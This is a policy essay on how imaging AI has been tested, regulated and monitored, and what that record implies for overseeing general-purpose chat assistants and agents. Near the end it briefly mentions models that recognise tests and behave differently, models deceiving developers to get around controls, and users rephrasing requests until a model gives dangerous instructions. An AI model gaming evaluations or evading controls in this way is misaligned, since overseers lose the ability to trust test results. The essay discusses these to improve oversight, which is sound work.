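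Agents must operate the viewing software as well as interpret the scan. *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for radiology agents, separates the two abilities by running tasks once with the correct findings supplied and once without. With the findings supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 for marking them on the images and 1.00 for assigning a BI-RADS rating. When it had to find them itself, its scores fell to 0.02 and 0.64. GPT-5.4's scores fell from 0.98 to 0.03 for marking and from 1.00 to 0.32 for the rating. The agents could use the software but couldn't reliably interpret the scan. A hospital that tested only whether an agent completed its workflow would miss these errors in interpretation.

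### Drafting reports

The best evidence on report drafting in ordinary hospital work comes from Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. Their 12-hospital system built a model that drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body. The model also receives the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray, if there is one. Radiologists could open the draft in their usual reporting software and edit it.

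The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. Average reporting time fell 15.5 percent, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speeding-up is unlikely to explain the drop. But the study wasn't randomized, and radiologists chose when to use a draft.

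Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the finished reports without knowing which had started as model drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. Later corrections were equally rare, with 17 among the assisted reports and 16 among the others. But the radiologists had edited the drafts heavily, with changes amounting to 31 percent of the words in a typical chest draft and 63 percent for other body parts. The results therefore reflect the radiologist and the model together, and don't show how accurate the drafts would have been without correction.

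The study did measure the model alone for one finding, an unexpected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that needed urgent attention. A program searched the model's drafts for this finding on 97,651 X-rays, without alerting anyone. It flagged 24 of the 33 such cases in radiologists' reports, a sensitivity of 72.7 percent. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 85 percent. Specificity was 99.9 percent. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

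Huang and colleagues cite sensitivities of 63 to 90 percent and specificities of 98 to 100 percent for commercial pneumothorax classifiers. The generative model's sensitivity falls within their range, but those classifiers read different X-rays and looked for any pneumothorax, including ones the doctors already knew about. The program raised 78 alerts in 80 days, whereas at 98 percent specificity it would have raised about 1,950 false ones. The model's draft helped limit false alerts because it described how severe the pneumothorax was and whether the patient already had a chest tube, which a simple "yes" leaves out.

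One hospital system's model may not be typical. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five report-drafting models on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated the drafts and the original radiologists' reports without being told who or what had written them. The table shows the percentage of ratings in each category.

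| Source of report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Usable with minor edits or none | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but two of the study's senior authors are affiliated with the company that makes it. Residents wrote many of the radiologists' original reports, and specialists covering for striking colleagues wrote the rest. The blinding was probably imperfect too, because MedGemma's typical report was 275 words long and a radiologist's was five. Even if AIRead's lead is overstated, the differences among the other four models are hard to dismiss. Lingshu had more than twice as many serious misses as MedGemma.

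Good prose was no sign of accuracy. The raters found Lingshu's language clearer than the radiologists', yet it missed all nine cases of pneumothorax.

### Errors that a yes-or-no answer cannot contain

Lim and colleagues counted content as invented only if no one could have obtained it from a single frontal X-ray. Examples include the patient's history and a comparison with another scan. They counted a nodule reported in a healthy lung as an ordinary false positive, as it would be for a classifier. Estimates of how often drafts contain invented content vary widely. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimates that 15 to 20 percent of generated reports contain unsupported statements. In her comparison of four models, the figure ranged from 5 to 55 percent.

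Made-up references to earlier scans are among the most worrying errors. In *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on X-rays for lung nodules and found that XrayGPT often referred to earlier studies, other views and other types of scan that nobody had supplied. Models probably learn to do this from the reports they are trained on, in which radiologists constantly compare one scan with the last. A made-up sentence such as "nodule unchanged since March" could persuade a doctor to cancel a follow-up. A detection program that marks spots on one image cannot make this error, because its output contains no claim about the past.

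A generative model may also answer without using the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by asking the same question about another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was the opposite. A model that read every X-ray correctly would change every answer. LLaVA-Med, a model trained for medicine, changed none, because it answered "yes" to everything. The three models that did use the image changed 48 to 54 percent of the answers they had originally got right. More recent general-purpose models also differ in whether they use the image. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-5.1 gained no significant benefit from seeing the exam's images, while Gemini 3 Pro did use them.

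Classifiers have a similar weakness when they learn shortcuts, such as the hospital markers in the pneumonia study. The classifier in the swap test changed only 59.5 percent of its correct answers. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, it answered "yes, the finding is present" to 84 percent of the questions. Of the three vision-language models, Gemma mostly refused to answer and pointed out that there was no chest, while the other two answered "no" whenever they answered. A classifier with only two possible outputs can't flag an unsuitable image unless its developer adds a separate check or a third answer, like the "doubt" option in Milvue's fracture software.

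Researchers can easily measure whether a model gives the same answer each time it reads a scan. *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* describes a test in which three older chatbots each read 172 X-rays three times, all from patients with pneumothorax. In patients over 12, ChatGPT-4o was right all three times in 69.6 percent of cases, and Gemini 2.0 in 57.4 percent. Gemini was nevertheless perfectly consistent on large pneumothoraces, so consistency was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Because every patient had the condition, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent on both consistency and accuracy.

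Classifiers don't fail in exactly this way, because they normally give the same answer each time for the same image. But a patient can still get a different answer at a different hospital. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison of commercial lung cancer detectors on chest X-rays, in which the products agreed very little about which patients to flag. This inconsistency is harder to notice than a chatbot's, because a hospital usually uses only one of the products.

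Agents can also corrupt correct information. In the version of *ABRA* that supplied the findings, smaller models sometimes altered them instead of passing them on. A detection program that only adds marks to an image cannot do this.

### Regulatory status

Software that drafts radiology reports is moving toward the American market. Aidoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had granted its First Read software a Breakthrough designation, which does not authorize its sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). First Read analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, and it extends the foundation model behind Aidoc's other products. In November, Harrison.ai received the same designation for software that drafts reports from the current scan, earlier scans and the patient's history.

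Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its software is investigational and that only 16 percent of devices with the designation have been authorized. The company reports that, in its own tests, the software's draft reports contained 63 percent of the abnormalities that unaided radiologists had missed, and cut reporting time by 49 percent in a pilot study. That time saving is about three times what Huang and colleagues measured in live use, which is a reason to wait for results from ordinary hospital work.

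Commercial general-purpose models aren't approved medical devices, as *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* points out, but anyone can use them. The Decoder reports that more and more people upload their X-rays and MRI scans to chatbots and trust the answers, which no radiologist has edited.

### Which property tracks reliability

People contrast imaging AI with generative models on four properties at once. Of these, the number of tasks fits the results best, or more precisely, whether someone built and tested the model for the task. Yang and colleagues' decision models could only choose from a list, and they usually fell well short of the best published systems on images. The drafting model in Huang and colleagues' study writes free text, but its developers trained it on their own hospitals' X-rays and reports, and it detected urgent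 pneumothorax about as well as commercial classifiers are reported to do. An earlier study compared a model built to write chest X-ray reports with GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model, on the same task. Raters ranked GPT-4Vision's reports last in 73.6 percent of cases (EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*).

The range of outputs a model can produce determines which errors it can make, but doesn't predict how many findings it will miss. Repeatability is an even weaker guide, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The effect of the training objective is the hardest to judge, because almost every comparison also changes the training data or model size.

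This ranking is tentative. Training on medical data doesn't guarantee good results. LLaVA-Med ignored the image, and the medical models in the second RadLE test were often confidently wrong. Those models are meant to answer many kinds of medical question, so they don't directly contradict the point about number of tasks, but some are also small or old, which could explain their scores equally well. Building a model for a single task doesn't guarantee good results either, since the three bleeding detectors in Stockholm performed unevenly. A much stronger test would be to run current general-purpose models several times each on the same head scans.

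## Whether lessons from imaging AI apply to general-purpose models

Even a fair test of chat assistants on head scans would cover only one of the countless jobs people give them. Drawing lessons from the imaging record for general-purpose models requires an argument from one kind of system to another, with three premises:

1. People use both kinds of system in conditions that differ from the tests.
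2. Many errors of both kinds of system show up only when someone counts results over many cases.
3. Imaging is the easier case, because the task is fixed, the user has training, and a later diagnosis often shows who was right.

If all this is true, a method of oversight that failed in imaging should do no better with chat assistants and agents.

### Conditions of use

The gap between tests and use is probably wider for general-purpose models, because a chat assistant, unlike a neck fracture detector, has no single task to test. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that success on licensing exams and simple case descriptions is a poor guide to performance in clinical work. They cite a study in which leading open models, given real patients' cases, did worse than doctors at diagnosis, interpreting laboratory results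 and following treatment guidelines.

Chat assistants also change often. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested a series of models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, sending each image three times with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" It counted how many answers stated that the model was not a medical professional. For mammograms, the share was 11.7 percent with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 1.7 percent with the August version and zero with the November version. The May result would not have held for the November version, although both were called GPT-4o.

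AI models don't always perform worse under new conditions. Some imaging products remained accurate at new hospitals, and a model trained on very broad data may encounter fewer inputs unlike its training data. A difference in conditions is a reason to distrust accuracy figures from elsewhere, but it isn't enough to estimate how wrong they are.

### Errors that only counting reveals

No single user could have noticed that the disclaimers were disappearing, because an answer without one looks normal. Sharma and colleagues found the decline by comparing totals across versions. (Their overall 2025 figure for images, 1.05 percent, seems to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26 to 69 percent of answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10 percent. The decline is still clear for OpenAI's models.) A small rise in missed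 tumors, or slightly worse advice for one group of users, would be just as hard to see in a single conversation.

Some errors of generative models are easier to spot. A patient who reads about an operation he never had can tell without statistics that something is wrong. So the second premise fits omissions, bias and poor calibration better than invented facts. But invented facts can be hard to trace once they spread, a risk Ong and colleagues describe in software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. If a doctor fails to delete an invented sentence, later notes may repeat it, and nobody can tell where it came from.

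### Is imaging the easier case?

The third premise is the weakest. A chat assistant has no fixed task and no trained user, and if it advises someone on whether to accept a legal settlement, perhaps no later event will show whether the advice was good. Yet many of its other tasks are easier to check than the reading of a scan. If an assistant writes a program that crashes, the user finds out in seconds, whereas a missed tumor may go unnoticed for a year.

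Oversight of imaging AI may also have been poor for reasons other than difficulty. Hospitals could have counted their software's misses, as the Stockholm researchers did, but counting costs money and few hospitals had much incentive. A large AI developer has more money and engineers than most hospitals, and might succeed where they didn't try. But device makers had a legal duty to report failures, and most still seem to have reported very few. Whether a weakness in overseeing imaging AI carries over to general-purpose models depends on whether its cause also applies to them. The last column below concerns an assistant that runs on its developer's servers.

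| Weakness in imaging | Main cause | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures often didn't hold elsewhere | Patients, scanners and versions differed | Same cause, plus tasks that nobody tested |
| Few reports of errors | One miss looks like normal performance, and reporting takes effort | Same cause, and users often don't know the right answer |
| No failure rates | No public count of uses or failures | Developer can count uses, but often not failures |
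| Reviewers accepted wrong results | Too much trust in the software | Same cause, and many users lack the training to disagree |

### Logs held by developers

Central logs are the best reason to expect general-purpose models to be easier to monitor than imaging AI. Every question and answer passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can count uses, compare versions and search millions of conversations for a known fault. Hospitals have nothing comparable, and a clinic that sees few bleeds would need most of a year to collect enough cases to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity. A popular assistant might handle that many X-rays in a day.

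Developers already know a good deal about how people use their products. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company presumably got this figure by sorting conversations by subject. Ong and colleagues say that nobody can track the use of medical language models for unapproved purposes. That may be true of regulators, but it seems less true of developers.

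But a log of the model's answers doesn't show whether they were right. A user's next message may reveal an error in an assistant's code, but proof that it misread an X-ray arrives months later, in a hospital record that the developer can't see. Long answers also take a lot of work to score, and Ong and colleagues expect continuous monitoring to be hard to automate because it needs human evaluators.

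Some uses leave no central log. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. A company that builds a medical product on another firm's model may not have full logs either. The FDA has suggested that model developers could tell the agency, in a confidential file, whether audit logs are available (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

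### Users who can ask questions

Users of a chat assistant can also read its reasoning and challenge it, while a radiologist can't ask a detector why it left a shadow unmarked. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI to decode their medical* describes a 77-year-old woman who asked Claude to explain the results of an imaging study and felt better prepared for her doctor's appointment. Experts do correct text. In a study by Huang and colleagues, radiologists changed nearly a third of the words in a typical chest X-ray draft.

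However, most people who consult an assistant about an X-ray are not radiologists. Scientific American also reports an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in February, in which people tried to diagnose a hypothetical condition using language models. They reached the right conclusion only about a third of the time. The article doesn't give results for people without a model, so this isn't evidence that the models made them less accurate. But it does suggest that being able to converse with a model does little to protect someone who can't judge its answers.

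### One X-ray, two systems

Suppose a man's chest X-ray shows a small tumor, partly hidden by a rib. His hospital runs the image through a cleared program that marks suspected nodules. The program marks nothing, and the radiologist overlooks the tumor too. At home, the man uploads the same image to a chat assistant, asks what it means, and reads that his lungs look clear. Ten months later, a CT scan shows the tumor, which has spread.

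The detector's maker had to test for this error before selling the program. The maker ran it on X-rays with known nodules and gave the results to the FDA, so both have an estimate of how many nodules it misses, even if the hospital can't find that figure in the public summary. The assistant's developer may have tested it on medical questions, and independent researchers have tried several such models on lung nodules. But nobody had to measure how often this version misses a tumor before the man could use it.

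After the CT scan, a radiologist will probably look back at the old X-ray, see the tumor and perhaps check what the detector did. The detector's maker learns of the miss if the hospital tells it. The doctors won't hear about the assistant unless the man mentions it. The assistant's developer may still have the X-ray and the assistant's answer, but not the CT scan that shows the answer was wrong.

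A chatbot's developer may not hear about a mistake even when a doctor does. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, complained to Scientific American of having to spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice, and nothing in that conversation reaches the developer.

The detector's maker, and possibly the hospital, must report the miss to the FDA once they know it may have contributed to a serious injury, although the maker could treat it as one of the misses it had declared. The device rules don't require anyone to report a miss by the assistant unless the law treats the assistant as a device.

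In practice, a miss by an imaging detector may be as invisible as a miss by a general-purpose model, since Hardian Health found no reports for several types of radiology software. The detector's clearest advantage is that someone had to estimate its miss rate before patients depended on it.

### Why the law treats them differently

Imaging AI and a general-purpose model can analyze the same image and cause the same harm, but the law treats them differently based on intended use. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software intended to analyze a medical image for purposes such as diagnosis remains a device. The guidance eased the rules for some software that advises doctors, but Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expected little effect on traditional radiology AI (Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

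A general-purpose assistant fits this scheme badly. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA states that foundation models generally have no specific medical device use, but that products giving patients a diagnosis of their own condition are devices it intends to oversee. An assistant that drafts leases and also interprets X-rays resembles both kinds of product.

Developers say that their assistants are not for diagnosis. Anthropic told Scientific American that Claude is "not designed or marketed for making clinical diagnoses". OpenAI says the same about ChatGPT's health service, which it launched in January 2026. In July, it rolled out a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Users may never see these disclaimers in the answers they get. When Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet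 about chest X-rays in early 2025, the answers contained no disclaimers, though the researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as one.

A company's own statement doesn't settle what its product's intended use is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as the company's objective intent. The company's claims, the product's design or the circumstances of distribution may show that intent. Relevant circumstances include the company knowing that people use the product for something it doesn't advertise. The regulation makes an exception when the maker of an authorized or exempt device merely knows that healthcare providers use it in an unapproved way. As worded, that exception doesn't cover patients using an assistant that the FDA has never reviewed.

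The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues on these grounds that ChatGPT Health is already a device. People will use it to diagnose themselves, and Martin and Peile regard the lack of restrictions against this as part of its design. They are right that a disclaimer isn't decisive. It is less clear that omitting a safeguard shows an intent to diagnose, since the same reasoning might make a search engine a device. Their case would be stronger for an assistant that interprets X-rays than for one that explains laboratory terms, because the FDA has long regulated image analysis.

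The FDA does not currently regulate commercial chatbots, which MedTech Dive describes as outside its purview. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said of products like ChatGPT and Google that only provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables decision support tools*), but added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns.

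The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper doesn't resolve the question either. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't specify which generative functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also did not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority.

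The replies pull in different directions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to keep tools that don't meet the legal definition out of the framework. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November and had yet to set a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

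### Harms that error rates don't describe

Changing the legal status of assistants would not address harms that device reporting was never designed to capture. A device report describes a product, an event and usually a patient who was hurt or could have been. Some of the most serious concerns about general-purpose models don't fit this format.

Deliberate misuse is one difference between imaging AI and general-purpose models. A bleeding detector's sensitivity predicts its misses because bleeds don't change to avoid detection, but a person who wants dangerous instructions from an assistant can keep rephrasing the request. If the assistant refuses 99.9 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That person won't report the failure, and the victims may never have used the product.

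Agents raise a different problem because they can send messages, delete files or move money before anyone reads their output. Cleared radiology products almost always leave the final decision to a doctor, so their record provides little evidence about unsupervised action. The FDA has asked how autonomy, tool use and chains of related actions should affect its standards for agents that count as devices. Hall Render notes that many other healthcare agents, such as those that coordinate care or contact patients, may fall outside the agency's jurisdiction.

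The usual method of counting failures doesn't work for very rare, very large losses. A hospital can estimate a 10 percent miss rate from a few hundred bleeds. To be 95 percent confident that something happens in fewer than one in 100 million conversations, a developer would have to observe about 300 million conversations without a case. ChatGPT may handle that many health conversations in a week, so there are enough to observe. But an event that occurs once in 100 million conversations would happen about three times in that week, and if one such event could kill thousands of people, nobody should wait for it to happen in order to measure the rate.

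Finally, some language models can recognize a test and behave differently in it. The pneumonia networks that learned to recognize hospitals are a partial parallel, but testing them on X-rays from an outside hospital exposed that problem. A model that recognizes tests may behave well on any case that looks like part of one, wherever the case comes from. Evaluators would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or records of ordinary use. Data collected after release is therefore more valuable for general-purpose models than for detectors.

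### Measurement and the size of the risk

The imaging record is most useful for deciding what to measure and how to interpret the results, even when the harm is nothing like a missed bleed. Suppose a developer uses a filter to find dangerous requests, and 100 of every million conversations contain one. With 99 percent sensitivity and specificity, the filter flags 99 of those conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. The same calculation applies to the head CT program at a clinic with few bleeds.

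Other lessons about measurement carry over too. A developer's report that it banned 500 accounts for misuse doesn't show how common misuse is, because the number also depends on how hard the developer looked. And a company that relies on employees to approve an agent's actions needs to test how often they stop a bad one, just as a hospital needs to test the radiologist and the software together.

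The imaging record can't be used to estimate how large the risks from general-purpose models are. Radiology software usually affects one patient at a time, with a doctor between the software and the patient. The 2 percent recall rate of stand-alone programs and the third of bleeds that two products missed in Stockholm can't be converted into the probability that an agent will empty a bank account or that someone will use a model to plan an attack. Neither the small number of reported injuries nor the missed bleeds are evidence of how safe or dangerous assistants are.

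## Oversight tools for general-purpose models, judged by the imaging record

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already require some developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the FDA has asked for views on how to test and monitor medical products that use generative AI. Regulators and hospitals have tried versions of most of these tools on imaging AI, so the imaging record helps in judging whether they are likely to work.

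### Incident reports

The number of reports in MAUDE depends on both how often products fail and how often people report the failures. Counts of reports about chat assistants would have the same problem. Suppose assistants A and B each answer 10 million health questions a week. A gives 50,000 harmfully wrong answers and B gives 5,000, but B could still have more reports because its developer looks for mistakes and reports a larger share of them.

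| Per week | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmfully wrong answers | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Reports | 5 | 50 |
| Share of errors reported | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Reports per million questions | 0.5 | 5 |

Judged by the number of reports, B looks ten times as dangerous as A, although it is ten times as safe. Dividing by the number of questions doesn't correct this, because B still has ten times as many reports per question. A regulator also needs to know what share of errors are reported, which requires someone to look for unreported ones.

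Random review would estimate how often each assistant makes harmful errors. If doctors graded 2,000 randomly chosen answers from each, they would expect to find about 10 harmful errors from A and 1 from B. At five minutes an answer, grading all 4,000 would take about 330 hours of doctors' time, which a large developer could easily afford. Individual reports would still be useful for errors too rare or strange to turn up in such a sample. A good reporting rule would therefore require developers to submit the number of uses and the results of a random review along with their incident reports.

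Such a rule could still hurt the more honest company. Journalists and lawyers would find 50 reports about B and 5 about A, and A's developer would have a reason not to look for problems. Regulators could keep the reports confidential, but the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting program hid many adverse events from the public until 2019, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report by the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank. It would be better to publish the error rates from random review next to the number of reports, so that B gets credit for its accuracy. But random review would mean that strangers read people's health questions, and doctors can't always tell from a conversation whether the advice was wrong.

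### What the incident laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for reporting. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

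California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | 30 days, or 5 if urgent action is needed |
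| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

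The reporting deadlines are mostly shorter than those for medical devices, but the American definitions of a reportable incident are much narrower. In California, a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, also counts if someone is hurt. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

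None of assistant A's 50,000 weekly errors would normally meet that definition, however many people they hurt one at a time. The chat assistant's error wouldn't either if it told a man with a small lung tumor that his X-ray looked clear. In the EU, this error might count as serious harm to health, because the AI Act includes harm a system causes indirectly, but the developer would first have to learn about the tumor. The Code suggests that developers search news, research and incident databases and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems, which is more than most makers of imaging software seem to do.

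None of these laws requires an incident report to state how often people used the model. A report in California must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A report under the EU Code should include more, such as a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses. Those details might give a regulator a partial denominator, though the Code doesn't require one.

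Knowing how much a model is used matters less for catastrophes than for ordinary errors. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the authorities need to know within days, however many harmless conversations it had that week. The California and New York laws may therefore work well for alerting authorities to catastrophes, but they won't show whether assistants are becoming more or less reliable. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymized summaries of the reports each year, but a low count won't be good evidence that incidents are rare until it is clear how hard developers look for them.

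### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. It covers only medical devices, so it would not apply to a general chat assistant unless the law treated that assistant as one. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

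The FDA is considering rating each function of a product on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale runs from giving information to urging a particular action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department carries a lot, even though both only give information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Urgent advice is still an instruction even with "talk to your doctor" added.

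The imaging record supports rating software on the two scales, because the same head CT program does far more harm when it replaces a radiologist than when it reorders a worklist. That program is not generative, but the scales suit it as well as they suit a chatbot. The FDA has given no obvious reason to use them only for generative devices.

The scales are also still vague. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each combination of ratings would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the two scales, told the agency that the line between informing and directing is not obvious and asked for worked examples. It also warned that abrupt boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk.

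Many companies will build devices on foundation models they can't inspect. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file" for such models, in which the developer would confidentially describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. They would still have to prove that their own products are safe, and filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

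Voluntary disclosure has a poor record in imaging. When researchers asked the makers of bleeding detectors for their internal validation studies, none provided any. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could create an incentive by choosing only models with a complete file, but a small company may have little power over its supplier. The files would also be confidential, so hospitals would learn nothing from them directly.

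### Testing where people use the model

Hospitals could not tell from clearance which of the three Stockholm bleeding detectors was the strongest, but an independent test at the place of use would have shown them.

For a general-purpose model, the place of use is often a job rather than a building. A hospital that wants an assistant to answer patients' messages could first run it on real messages for a few weeks without sending the answers (shadow deployment). Clinicians with no ties to the developer would grade the answers, and the hospital would start sending them only if the error rate was below a limit set in advance. About 300 graded answers without a harmful error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 percent. It would take about 6,000 such answers to show that the rate is below assistant B's 0.05 percent.

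Shadow deployment is one of five ways the FDA suggests to confirm how a generative device performs. The others are tests on past patients' data, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. The agency would evaluate the finished product as configured for use, not the foundation model alone. Hall Render adds that the company making the device would choose the scoring rules, expert graders and pass marks before the test, which makes it harder to redefine success afterward.

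A small clinic or a school can't afford to grade 6,000 answers, and it would be wasteful for thousands of organizations to repeat nearly the same test. The healthcare providers who told the FDA in October that developers should be responsible for safety and performance have a reasonable argument. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for supplying products that continue to work well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". She also thinks healthcare institutions should vet the tools they use.

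Developers can't do all the testing because they don't have every customer's cases. An independent body could reasonably run one large test for each common job, while each customer runs a small one to catch gross failures. The FDA is considering a role for such bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They could maintain test data, run parts of the assessment or supply expert graders. Someone who uses a chat assistant at home has no institution to run even the small test, so the only realistic test of home use is an independent review of a sample of the developer's logs.

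### Control of changes

Recall data don't show when a company replaces the model inside a radiology product. Companies change chat assistants even more freely. Over several months, for example, GPT-4o stopped giving medical disclaimers on mammograms while its name stayed the same.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans cover changes that a company describes in advance. Covington dates them to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. They work best when the company controls the model. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognizes that a generative device may also change because its model keeps evolving or because another company updates the underlying foundation model. The agency's options for such changes range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

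A device maker may not know that its supplier has changed something. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether it would be enough to repeat a performance test every night, so that an unannounced change by a cloud company would show up as a change in the score. The check is sensible and inexpensive, but it can detect only changes that affect the cases in the test.

A rule for general-purpose models could require developers to give each version its own name, announce changes, keep the old version available for a while, and publish the results of the same safety tests for every version. Each version should be at least as good, within a fixed margin, as the one that passed the original test. If each update could instead lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity relative to the previous version, ten updates could lower a program's sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent without breaking the rule.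 The FDA's idea of repeating the tests from before sale against the same thresholds would prevent this. But developers may learn to do well on a test that never changes, so part of it should be secret and regularly replaced.

Developers will object that safety sometimes requires speed. If a developer finds that a certain phrase makes its model explain how to build a weapon, the repair shouldn't wait for two weeks of testing. An exception that let developers make urgent repairs first and test them afterward would deal with this, though companies might be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. A rule limited to new models would also miss the changes developers make all the time to instructions, filters and search tools, any of which can alter the model's answers. Requiring approval for every such change would be unworkable, so it would be more practical to test each one automatically and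 require a full review only when the results shift by more than a set amount.

### Permission that expires

An FDA clearance does not expire. The FDA moved the older mammography software into a lower risk class after two large studies had found no benefit from it. A regulator generally has to find something wrong with a product to get it off the market, which is difficult when hardly anyone is counting the product's errors.

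Permission that expires would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show regularly that its product still works. A lack of data would count against the company instead of in its favor. This tool addresses the main weakness of the imaging record more directly than any other, because a lack of reported problems in that record is easily mistaken for evidence of safety.

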